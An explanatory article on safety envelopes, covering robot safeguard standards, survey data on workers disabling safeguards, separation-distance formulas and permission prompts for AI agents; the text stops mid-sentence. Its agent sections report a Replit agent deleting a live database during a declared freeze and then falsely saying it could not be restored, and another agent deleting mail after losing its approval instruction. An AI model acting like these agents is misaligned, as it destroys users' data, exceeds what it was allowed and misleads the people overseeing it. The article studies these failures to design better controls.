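# Safety envelopes that hold when people break the rules of interaction, in collaborative robots and AI agents

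## From safety rules for people to limits on the machine

A safety envelope is a set of limits on what a machine can do, enforced so that harm to people stays below a stated level under stated assumptions. The limits may restrict where a robot arm can move, how fast it travels or how hard it can press. Robot engineers turned to safety envelopes after decades of relying on fences, training and warning signs. Much of that older protection was an interaction protocol, the rules a designer or employer expects people to follow around a machine, such as staying behind a line or switching the machine off before reaching in. A protocol protects people only while they follow it. Collaborative robots share their workspace with people and cannot depend on them to follow the rules. Developers of software agents built on language models now face a similar problem.

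### A death in Michigan

On July 21, 1984, a robot in a Michigan die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole. He died five days later. According to the CDC report *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, the robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a quench tank and put them into a trim press. Each cycle had 27 programmed steps and lasted about a minute. A safety rail ran along two sides of the robot's working area and had a gate with an electrical interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running while its gate is open.

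At about 1 p.m. the operator got inside, apparently without using the gate. Nobody knows why he went in, though an air gun lay beside him and he may have been blowing scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a four-inch-thick pole, stalled, and kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next station heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The rescuers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, then freed the man with one from another robot.

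The operator knew not to enter the robot's range while it was running. He had 15 years' experience in die casting and had recently finished a one-week robotics course that warned against it, and fellow workers who had seen him do it before had cautioned him. The field investigation in *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, from NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety, also found that he may not have needed to climb anything to get in. There was a 32-inch opening between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch opening between the far end of the rail and the trim press.

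CDC concluded that the rail was probably less effective at stopping people who meant to enter than people who stumbled or wandered toward the robot. Someone who had decided to go in could do so in seconds. The investigators also pointed to the pole, a safety measure meant to restrict unwanted movement of the arm. Neither the operator nor his colleagues seem to have noticed that it created a place where the robot could trap a person.

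NIOSH wrote that the victim's own behavior may have been the major factor in the accident, but its first recommendation was to use fences with interlocked gates instead of rails. By then the employer had put up a fence that closed the gaps. That December, NIOSH's public alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) also recommended motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors as a backup, so that the robot would stop whenever a worker crossed the barrier. Such a sensor works the same way whether the worker is careless, hurried or overconfident. The alert kept the old rule that operators should never be within reach of a running robot.

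Unauthorized entry was a real but minor source of injury at the time. In two surveys of nonfatal robot injuries that CDC cited, it accounted for 11.2% of cases in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. The largest share of injuries in both countries happened during programming or repair, when people had a legitimate reason to be close to the robot. Better fences would have done little for them. (CDC called the Michigan case the first documented robot fatality in the United States, but Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists an earlier one, that of Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant, also in Michigan, in January 1979.)

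### Foreseeable misuse and safe states

Machine designers now have terms for what went wrong, many of them from ISO 12100, the general machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces the standard's 2010 text. Under the standard, a rail is only an "impeding device", an obstacle that makes access to a hazard less likely without totally preventing it, whereas a guard is a physical barrier that forms part of the machine's protection.

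Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The examples in ISO 12100 include lapses of concentration, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the line of least resistance, and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. A designer has to account for such behavior when setting the limits of the machine, the first step of the risk assessment. The Michigan entry would easily qualify, because colleagues had already seen the man do it. The definition covers only behavior that a designer can predict.

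A safe state is one that the machine can enter and stay in without causing harm. *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first ISO safety standard for robots, required that after any foreseeable failure of a single component, the safety functions either keep working or leave the robot system in a safe condition. For a robot arm the safe state is usually standstill, but a stalled arm can still press on a person, as the Michigan robot did on the man's chest.

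### The order of protection

ISO 12100 also sets the order in which a designer may use different kinds of protection. The first step is inherently safe design, which means changing the machine to remove or reduce the hazard. The second is safeguarding, which uses guards and protective devices such as light curtains against hazards that the designer cannot practicably remove. The third is information for use, which covers any remaining risk with warnings, instructions and advice on training. A designer may not skip a practicable step by relying on a later one.

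For the pole in Michigan, the first step would have been to change the geometry. ISO 12100 recommends either widening the gap between moving parts until the body can enter it safely or narrowing it until no part of the body fits. The second step would have been to install a full fence with a sensor behind it. The plant had put a good deal of its effort into the third step, through the course and the on-the-job instructions.

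Features built into the machine come first because they are likely to remain effective, whereas experience has shown that people violate even well-designed safeguards and may not follow instructions. Standards Malaysia's text therefore tells designers to allow for the "relatively low reliability" of measures that depend on correct behavior, attention, skill or training, compared with proven technical measures. It also tells them to consider the incentive to defeat a safeguard, for example when it slows production. Later surveys of disabled safeguards suggest that this incentive is often strong. ISO's draft revision of the standard keeps the three-step method and the treatment of foreseeable misuse.

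Safety envelopes can span more than one step. Building an arm so light and weak that it cannot injure anyone is inherently safe design. Slowing a powerful arm when a scanner detects a person is safeguarding, which works only while the scanner and controller are working. Most collaborative installations probably need both.

### How the robot standards changed

The 1992 robot standard based accident prevention on two principles. Nobody should be in the safeguarded space during automatic operation, and when someone had to enter, for instance to program the robot, hazards should be eliminated or at least reduced. For such visits, ISO defined a reduced speed meant to give people time to step back or stop the robot. This speed limit was an early form of safety envelope, though it applied only in the exceptional case that someone was inside the safeguarded space.

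ISO 10218-1, the edition that replaced it in 2006, already had requirements for collaborative operation, which are listed in the contents of ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006). In 2011 ISO revised that document and added a second part for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a working installation. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions in detail in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Their comparison shows that the 2011 edition defined collaborative operation, so their statement that it did not address collaborative robotics is too strong. But designers still lacked a full method, with figures for how fast a robot could move near a person and how hard it could touch one.

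In 2016, ISO published *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066), a technical specification that gives guidance for a robot and a person in the same workspace. Its introduction explains that the older practice was to keep operators out while the robot was active, so many jobs that need some human intervention could not be automated with robots. Two of the specification's four methods matter most for safety envelopes. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to a person and slows or stops the robot before contact is possible. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force, pressure or energy below limits for injury or pain.

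The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of this material, mainly into Part 2, on applications. The specification is still in print, though ISO (2016) lists it as due for revision. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 1, *Robotics* (2025), ISO explains that collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone, so only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, a gentle arm is still dangerous if it holds a laser cutter. Manufacturing Dive reports that the American standard, R15.06, has made the same change. A manufacturer can no longer establish that an application is collaborative by selling the robot as a "cobot".

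The 2025 edition of Part 1 also added misuse to its scope. The 2011 scope, as summarized by ISO (2011), does not mention misuse, while the 2025 scope covers intended use and "specified conditions of misuse which are reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer" (ISO, 2025). Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has the same clause but refers to the integrator instead of the manufacturer. The change is smaller than it may appear, because ISO 12100 already required designers to consider foreseeable misuse. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2011 edition mentioned ISO 12100 only in a note to its chapter on risk assessment, whereas the 2025 edition makes it the binding method.

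The new edition still makes assumptions about people, since it applies to workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. An integrator who follows it exactly has no assurance that the robot will be safe around a child who walks onto the factory floor.

### A weaker assumption about people

An envelope changes the assumption on which safety depends. A rail and a training course keep the operator safe if he obeys the rules. A sensor that stops the robot keeps him safe if he cannot cross the remaining distance faster than the designer allowed for. The separation formula in the robot standards is based on this second assumption. It rules out less behaviour than the first, so it holds for obedient workers and nearly all disobedient ones, but someone who runs, falls or reaches in from an unexpected side may still break it.

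Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, put this comparison into mathematics. Let *C* be the machine's controller, *E* a model of how people and everything else around the machine should behave, and *P* a safety property. Ordinary verification checks that *C* running together with *E* always satisfies *P*. The authors then add a deviation *d* to *E*, that is, a set of extra steps that the expected behavior does not include. If *P* still holds with the enlarged environment, the controller is robust to *d*. They need only consider added steps, because taking behavior away from a safe system cannot make it unsafe. The collection of all the largest deviations that the controller survives, written Δ, measures how much departure from the protocol it can take. (They call Δ itself the safety envelope, so their term describes the tolerated behavior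 and not the limits on the machine that make it tolerable.)

The paper's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In the model, a nurse types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron mode, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The safety property requires a component called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. If the nurse follows this sequence, both the Therac-25 and the Therac-20, the machine it is compared with, are safe, so a standard check cannot tell them apart. Calculating Δ for each machine showed that the Therac-25 tolerates some deviations, such as a nurse repeatedly pressing Enter after choosing a mode, but strictly fewer than the Therac-20. The difference exposed a critical software bug in the Therac-25, and fixing it in the model made the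 two machines equally robust.

The result is a good argument for judging a machine by what happens when people depart from the procedure, but the analysis still depends on assumptions. The designer can exclude deviations as physically infeasible, and may be wrong. The extra steps can only combine states and actions already in the model, so Δ, however large, omits any action the modelers never represented, such as a nurse pulling out a cable. Likewise, a claim that a robot installation is safe whatever people do needs to list what it covers: how fast people move, which parts of the body the robot might strike, and whether people can reach the sensor settings.

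AI agents are a newer case in which safety depends on a person's compliance. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or spending money. A common protection is the permission prompt, a request for a person's approval before the agent's next action. It protects users only if they read it, understand what the action would do and refuse when they should. Approving out of habit, or switching the prompts off to finish sooner, is foreseeable misuse, much like stepping past the rail to clear scrap. A designer who took such misuse seriously would look for limits that don't depend on the user's response. For example, an agent with no access to a payment account cannot spend from it, even if the user approves the payment. The analogy with robots is imperfect because engineers can measure how fast people walk and how much pressure they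 can bear, but no comparable physical bound applies to what a person might approve. An agent's limits therefore have to come from what it can access.

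## Finding out how people will break the rules

ISO 12100 requires designers to allow for predictable misuse but gives no criteria for deciding what is predictable. Drawing on their work at Omron, a Japanese maker of automation equipment, Tsukiyama and Taketa report in *Safety Design Method for Interactive Manufacturing System* that designers therefore rely on their own experience and imagination. As a result, some spend their effort on very unlikely accidents while others miss serious hazards. It is better to begin with evidence of what people do around similar machines, why they do it and how often.

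### Errors, shortcuts and disabled safeguards

People sometimes break the rules of interaction without meaning to. Tsukiyama and Taketa distinguish slips, such as putting a hand in the wrong place, from lapses, such as forgetting a step, and from mistakes, in which someone acts as intended but has misread the situation. Threats of punishment are unlikely to prevent these errors because they aren't deliberate. The machine has to stay safe when a slip or lapse occurs, and its layout and displays should make mistakes less likely.

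A worker who takes a shortcut knows the procedure and deliberately skips part of it, usually to save time or keep the line running. Disabling a safeguard is also deliberate, but it has wider effects because it changes the machine. Bridging the switch on a gate removes the protection for everyone who uses the gate afterwards, while climbing over a rail mainly endangers the climber.

Other people never learned the rules, or don't know that the machine has changed. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined about 200 German machines with disabled safeguards. Their full report, available from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), shows that more than 20% of the operators had received no instruction. Perhaps more worrying, 5% did not know that anyone had tampered with the machine they were using.

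A working sensor protects all these people. Disabling it removes that protection, so a designer especially needs to know how often people disable sensors.

### How often people disable safeguards

Apfeld and colleagues used two questionnaires. The first, completed by 940 people, asked for general estimates. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other participants in training courses. Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire during routine visits to metalworking plants, whenever they found a disabled safeguard or an employee pointed one out. Ideally, they filled it in with the machine's operator. The resulting 202 cases show how and why people tamper with machines, but not how common tampering is, because the researchers collected no cases without it. They also warned that the sample may favor easily seen tampering over changes to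 software.

The 940 respondents estimated that people had disabled just under 37% of safeguards, permanently or temporarily. Company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. A DGUV press release applies the 37% figure to machines ("at least 37%"), but the questionnaire asked about safeguards, and one machine can have several.

Between 2020 and 2022, DGUV's research institute, IFA, ran a broader survey, advertising a short questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media. Most of the 839 respondents were safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports that, on average, they estimated that people disable safeguards on 27.2% of machines. That figure is made up of 17.2% where people disable the safeguards for certain tasks and then restore them, and 10% where the safeguards stay disabled. Individual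 answers varied widely, and people who respond to an advertised survey about tampering may not be typical of their profession.

The drop from 37% to 27% is limited evidence that tampering declined, because the earlier figure counts safeguards in metalworking and the later figure counts machines in all sectors. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the later estimate is 39.6%. However, most respondents (57.3%) believed that tampering had declined over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had increased.

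People tamper with safeguards most often when something has interrupted normal production. 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often disable safeguards, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. The old Japanese and Swedish surveys of robot injuries found a similar pattern.

How often people disable a safeguard also depends on its type. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently disable movable guards, such as gates with interlocks, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV attributes the lower figure for protective devices to their being less of a hindrance. This is fairly good news for collaborative robots, since many of their envelopes rely on sensors, but a scanner that stops the robot every few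 minutes would probably lose that advantage.

Of the respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a disabled safeguard, while 16.9% could clearly rule this out. DGUV treated the first group's companies as tolerating tampering, at least in some circumstances, and compared the two groups.

| | Tampering tolerated | Tampering not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with safeguards disabled, temporarily or permanently | 33% | 22.9% |
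| Machines with safeguards disabled permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who knew of an accident caused by tampering | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The last row, which DGUV calls an accident rate, is the share of respondents who reported at least one accident at any time. The comparison cannot show that tolerance causes tampering, because the same people reported both, and someone who looks closely will notice more of both. Managers probably do have some influence, since in the 2006 cases, 14% of respondents said that the company expected operators to tamper with the machine.

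### Safeguards that get in the way

People disable safeguards mainly because the safeguards obstruct their work. When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about motives, 43% of the answers concerned time: faster work (22%), pressure to perform (14%) and higher output (7%). Only 3% described tampering as a sporting challenge. Operators of the inspected machines also complained that guards blocked their view of the tool or workpiece.

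Where people had disabled a safeguard for setup or automatic running, about 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard in place. Obsolete equipment does not explain the problem, because 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown people how to get around the safeguard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or code.

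Tampering also took only about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three quarters of cases required no special tool or key. A common method was to remove the actuator, the part on a gate that operates the switch when the gate closes, and plug it directly into the switch. Most people could have restored the safeguard just as quickly, but in 69% of the cases where they had disabled one for a particular task, they left it disabled when the machine went back to automatic operation.

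Experience then makes the danger seem smaller. Inspectors and safety specialists rated the hazard from tampering at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues explain that people who repeatedly take a risk without harm come to see it as safe. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near misses had already happened at the machines in the sample, though tampering may not have caused all of them.

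IFA turned the finding about obstruction into an assessment matrix, which is also part of ISO 14119, the standard for interlocking devices. IFA's *A new app* (2018) explains the procedure. The assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its safeguards and every task that people do inside the protected area. For each combination of task and safeguard, the assessor asks whether the operating mode permits the task and whether someone can do it without disabling the safeguard. If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, whatever the rest of the matrix shows. Otherwise the assessor ranks the benefits of disabling the safeguard, such as higher output or a better view, and counts even a minor benefit as an incentive.

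Suppose a worker has to watch a robot's gripper up close while adjusting it, but the robot cannot move with the gate open. The matrix would mark the robot cell as unsafe before anyone had tampered with it. If the designer adds a slow mode that works with the gate open, the task becomes possible, though the worker may still save time by bypassing the gate switch and running the robot at full speed. IFA's *MaSeM*, the current web version, can cover several safeguards on one machine, and IFA advises that only people familiar with the machine's operation should use the tool.

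*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a longer tool inspired by the same standard, which safety practitioners at four companies tried. The 72 possible incentives it lists include forgetting to use a safeguard and not knowing that one is required, so the tool also covers errors and missing instruction. At one company, opening a robot's enclosure to program it triggered an emergency stop. The practitioners rated the probability of bypassing this safeguard as high and identified 16 incentives, including that it meant extra work and was easy to disable. Their ratings for different guards on a single lathe at the same company ranged from low to significant, so a designer who assesses only the machine as a whole would miss these differences.

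Designers can use the same analysis to choose measures against tampering. The first aim in DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, is to prevent any incentive to tamper by giving people a good view and a safe operating mode for every task. DGUV considers it a design fault if a machine lacks a suitable setup mode, because people will inevitably run that machine with its safeguards disabled. It also says designers must make a special mode hard to misuse in normal production.

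The second aim is to make tampering harder. Manufacturers should not supply spare actuators with the machine, and they can attach the original with single-use screws, although DGUV notes that they usually don't. The third is to detect tampering. A controller can check whether a gate switch changes state when the work sequence requires the gate to open. If the switch never changes, it has probably been bridged. In the survey, 72.4% of respondents thought intelligent safeguards, including controllers that detect tampering, would help, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. According to IFA's Stefan Otto, quoted by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, superiors are the best protection until user-friendly safeguards that resist tampering are available everywhere.

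An overcautious envelope can be less safe than a well-fitted one. If a robot stops whenever someone walks past at a harmless distance, workers have a reason to shrink the scanner's detection zone or switch the scanner off.

### Predicting misuse of a new installation

Designers cannot survey the users of a machine that does not exist yet, but they can write accident scenarios for it. Tsukiyama and Taketa do this by combining the kinds of human behavior with the places where a person could meet the robot, and writing a scenario for each combination. They applied the method to a cell in which an operator puts a part into a shared space and a robot takes it away to fasten screws. This gave them eight scenarios, four for the shared space and four for the robot's own area.

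Tsukiyama and Taketa count every scenario that results from a slip, lapse or mistake as foreseeable. Deliberate misuse is foreseeable if the person would be trying to work faster, make the job easier or keep production going, and the designer must then assess its risk. In the Omron cell, an operator might learn the robot's timing and reach in to replace a tray of screws while the robot was busy elsewhere. The robot normally replaces the tray, but doing it by hand could save time, so this misuse is foreseeable. Tsukiyama and Taketa excluded tampering with the sensor that detects a new part because they judged that it would save no time and attributed it to curiosity or a prank.

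The rule is practical, and it fits the German evidence that most tampering makes work quicker or easier. However, it depends on the designer's guess about what people stand to gain. An operator might well trigger that sensor by hand to get the robot moving after a fault, which would make the excluded scenario foreseeable. The injury is also the same whatever the motive, so a limit should cover pranks where it can do so at little extra cost. Machine designers generally ignore malicious use, which would be hard to defend for software agents exposed to the internet.

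Simulation can find combinations of actions that nobody thought to list. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches for the behaviors most likely to be dangerous, because simulating only the expected behavior can miss critical hazards and simulating every possible behavior would take too much computing. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the simulated worker learns to provoke unsafe situations. The researchers tested this approach on six industrial workplaces with different hazards and safety configurations.

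*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) describes one dangerous sequence. A worker starts the robot in safety override mode, in which the safety stop does not work, then fetches a part from a storage table and sets it down at the running robot. Apart from the override, each step is a normal part of the job, so a review of individual actions could easily overlook the danger. The researchers replayed such sequences in a more detailed simulation and scored them by the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the estimated force of a collision. Their search covered only sequences up to a fixed length and, as in the Therac-25 analysis, only actions already in the model.

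### Approving an agent's actions without reading them

Developers of AI agents can observe misuse more directly, because their software can record what users do. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has a manual mode that shows users permission prompts before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

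The 97% figure is not by itself evidence of carelessness, since most of the actions were probably harmless. The contrast with plans suggests that people pay attention when they see a few substantial proposals instead of dozens or hundreds of small ones. The contrast may overstate the difference in attention, though, because rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves certain shell commands. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python that can run almost any code, so a rule that looks narrow may remove most of the protection.

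Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice danger when they do see a permission prompt. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if they did.

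Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the check had let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate from 89% to 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

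The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation. But testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the decline could be because the late group included more people who were careless from the start.

The experiment has other limits. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the automatic check the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behavior, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands.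 Even if real users were twice as vigilant as the testers, they would miss nearly three quarters of dangerous commands.

Better awareness may not solve the problem. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. Those who knew of more incidents were no more careful in approving actions, after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For six of the seven types of action, developers working in safety-critical settings reported approving without close review more often than others did. Training might change the behavior of the German operators, who underestimated the danger, but these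 developers already took it seriously.

### Estimates, logs and a staged test

The German percentages and Anthropic's measure different things, and the similarity between 27.2% of machines and 25% of sessions is a coincidence. The German figures are estimates by experts, who may overlook hidden tampering or remember the worst plants best. But the experts know the workplaces, and the 2006 team later examined real machines and asked operators for their reasons. Anthropic's approval and bypass rates record what users did, so they do not depend on memory, but they cannot show whether someone read a prompt or whether the action was dangerous. The staged test can show both because the right answer was always to refuse, but only for an artificial task.

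Together they provide fairly strong evidence that a check that repeatedly interrupts people's work gives them a reason to remove it. They also show that a permission prompt, unlike a light curtain, can fail while working as designed. The rate at which people switch prompts off is therefore only a lower limit on how often the protection fails.

### An instruction as the only barrier

Users can also misjudge what will restrain the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then wrongly told him that it could not restore the data, and Lemkin recovered the database himself.

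The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no separate control blocked changes to the database. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on July 20, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He concluded that vibe coding services like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". The agent's apology and its account of its motives are poor evidence of what went wrong.

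Lemkin was relying on what ISO 12100 calls information for use, except that the machine, rather than the user, was supposed to follow the instructions. It is easy to foresee that users, especially those who are not programmers, will assume that a clearly worded order makes an action impossible. Replit's response included automatically separating development databases from live ones, which limits what the agent can reach while someone is building an app, and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

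An instruction can also disappear without anyone withdrawing it. Willison reproduces a post by Summer Yue, who had asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent kept running commands to clear out old mail while she told it to stop.

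## Stopping a robot before a person can reach it

A designer can protect people who ignore the rules by making sure the robot always stops before they reach it. To work out how far away a person must be when the robot begins to stop, the designer needs to know how fast a person can approach and how long the robot takes to stop.

### A fixed light curtain

A light curtain is a set of light beams across an opening, and the machine stops when something interrupts a beam. The standard for placing such devices is ISO 13855, or ISO's *Positioning of safeguards with respect to the approach of the human body* (2024). Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, use its long-standing formula for a light curtain:

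*S* = *KT* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance from the curtain to the danger, *K* is the person's approach speed, and *T* is the time the machine takes to stop after a beam is interrupted. *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the curtain detects it. If the smallest object the curtain reliably detects is *d* millimeters wide, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) mm.

If a person walks at 1,600 mm per second and the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person can cover 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm before it stops. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm, so the curtain must be at least 800 + 128 = 928 mm from the danger.

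In this example, the stopping time affects the required distance more than the curtain's resolution does. A curtain that detects 14 mm objects could sit 128 mm closer to the robot, while stopping in 0.3 seconds would allow it to sit 320 mm closer. If worn brakes add a tenth of a second, the curtain is 160 mm too close. A designer who measures the stopping time has to use the longest of ten measurements, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz.

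The standard has two approach speeds: 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand or arm, and 1,600 mm per second for a walking person. Pilz explains that if the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but the result may not be below 500 mm. The lower speed is presumably allowed because someone farther away has to walk before they can reach the machine. Here the higher speed gives 1,128 mm, so the designer may use the lower speed, which gives 928 mm. The 2024 edition also replaces *C* with two allowances, one for reaching past the safeguard and one for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

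The formula covers only people who come through the curtain. ISO 13855 also requires designers to consider whether someone could reach over, under or around it, and to prevent a restart while a person is standing between the curtain and the machine. At the Michigan plant, a curtain across only the gate would not have protected anyone who went through the openings beside the rail.

### When the robot moves too

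The robot may also move toward the curtain. Ding and colleagues set up a light curtain for a walking humanoid robot in a 3 by 1.5 m cell and estimated that the robot could take about 1.1 seconds to respond and stop. A walking person covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the cell's shorter side, and the robot's movement toward the person adds to that distance.

A fixed curtain has to suit the robot's worst moment. In speed and separation monitoring, the system instead recalculates the distance as the person and the robot move. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula from ISO's 2016 specification:

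*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

The robot must stop or slow down when the gap between it and a person shrinks to the protective separation distance, *Sp*. Slowing down is an option because a slower robot needs a smaller *Sp*. If the system cannot measure the person's speed, it uses 1.6 m/s at separations above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below that.

Suppose the robot is approaching the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds until it stops, so its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. The table gives each term for a person who walks toward the robot and for one who runs.

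| Term | What it allows for | Walking at 1.6 m/s | Running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 3 × 0.4 = 1.20 m |
| *Sr* | The robot's movement while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| *Ss* | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far part of the body can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
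| *Zd* | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| *Zr* | Error in the robot's position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| *Sp* | Total | 1.05 m | 1.61 m |

The robot has to start reacting when a walking person is 1.05 m away, and more than half of that distance allows for the person's movement. If the person is running and the robot still waits until 1.05 m, they collide after about 0.28 seconds, with the robot moving at about 0.4 m/s. This calculation leaves out measurement error and outstretched arms, so the real collision could be worse. The sensor, controller and brakes all work as designed, and the guarantee fails only because the person is faster than the designer assumed.

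ISO 13855 leaves running, jumping and falling out of its calculations and covers only people aged 14 or older. It describes its speeds as proven in practice but warns that other kinds of approach can be faster. However, ISO 12100 lists behaviour caused by pressure to keep the machine running as foreseeable misuse, and this includes a worker running to clear a jam. A designer who applies the distance formula correctly therefore still has to address running in the risk assessment, perhaps with a longer distance or obstacles that prevent a direct approach. With a longer distance, such as 1.61 m, the robot will stop for more passers-by.

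The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a separate formula for moving machinery, which adds a term for the machine's travel. As Pilz gives it, that term is 0.25 m in the example, equal to *Sr* plus *Ss*. It is larger if the robot could still be speeding up while its controller reacts.

### Detecting a reaching hand

The distance is useful only if the sensor detects the person in time. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, tested speed and separation monitoring with a prototype laser scanner developed for railways. The robot moved at only 0.2 m/s, but each scan took 0.2 seconds, processing took another 0.2 seconds, and the researchers allowed 0.512 seconds for the stop. With these figures, the robot needs a separation of about 1.8 m from a person approaching at 1.6 m/s.

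The researchers counted a test as passed if at least 20 cm remained between the person and the robot after the stop. All five slow walks toward the robot passed, as did two of the three tests in which the person stood still. When only the person's hands approached the robot, two of four tests failed because the system never detected the hands in one and detected them too late in the other. The researchers also mention a series of ten fast approaches, at about 1.6 m/s, of which only six passed.

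The robot avoided a collision in all of the team's own scenarios, and a prototype is weak evidence about certified scanners. But hands are a problem beyond this prototype, because hands and arms have the highest approach speed in ISO 13855 and are narrow enough for a coarse scanner to miss.

### Checking each movement in advance

The calculations so far assume the robot is heading straight for the person. Many of its movements go elsewhere, and a controller that knows the planned path can check whether the person could get in the way before the robot stops. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents such a check for robot arms that learn their movements by trial and error. A learned controller may output almost any action, and early in training its actions are random, so a separate program, called a shield,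 sits between the controller and the robot.

The shield relies on reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that a person or machine could occupy within a given time, assuming limits on how they move. For example, a hand that moves no faster than 1.6 m/s must be within 0.64 m of its starting point after 0.4 seconds. The shield enlarges this region to allow for the body part's size and for measurement error. The robot's reachable set is much smaller because the shield can compute it from the path the robot will follow.

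Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the shield uses larger shapes that are certain to contain them. These shapes are capsules (cylinders with a half-sphere at each end), which a computer can quickly check for overlap. The extra volume sometimes makes the robot stop needlessly, but it never causes the check to miss a possible collision.

The shield works in a loop:

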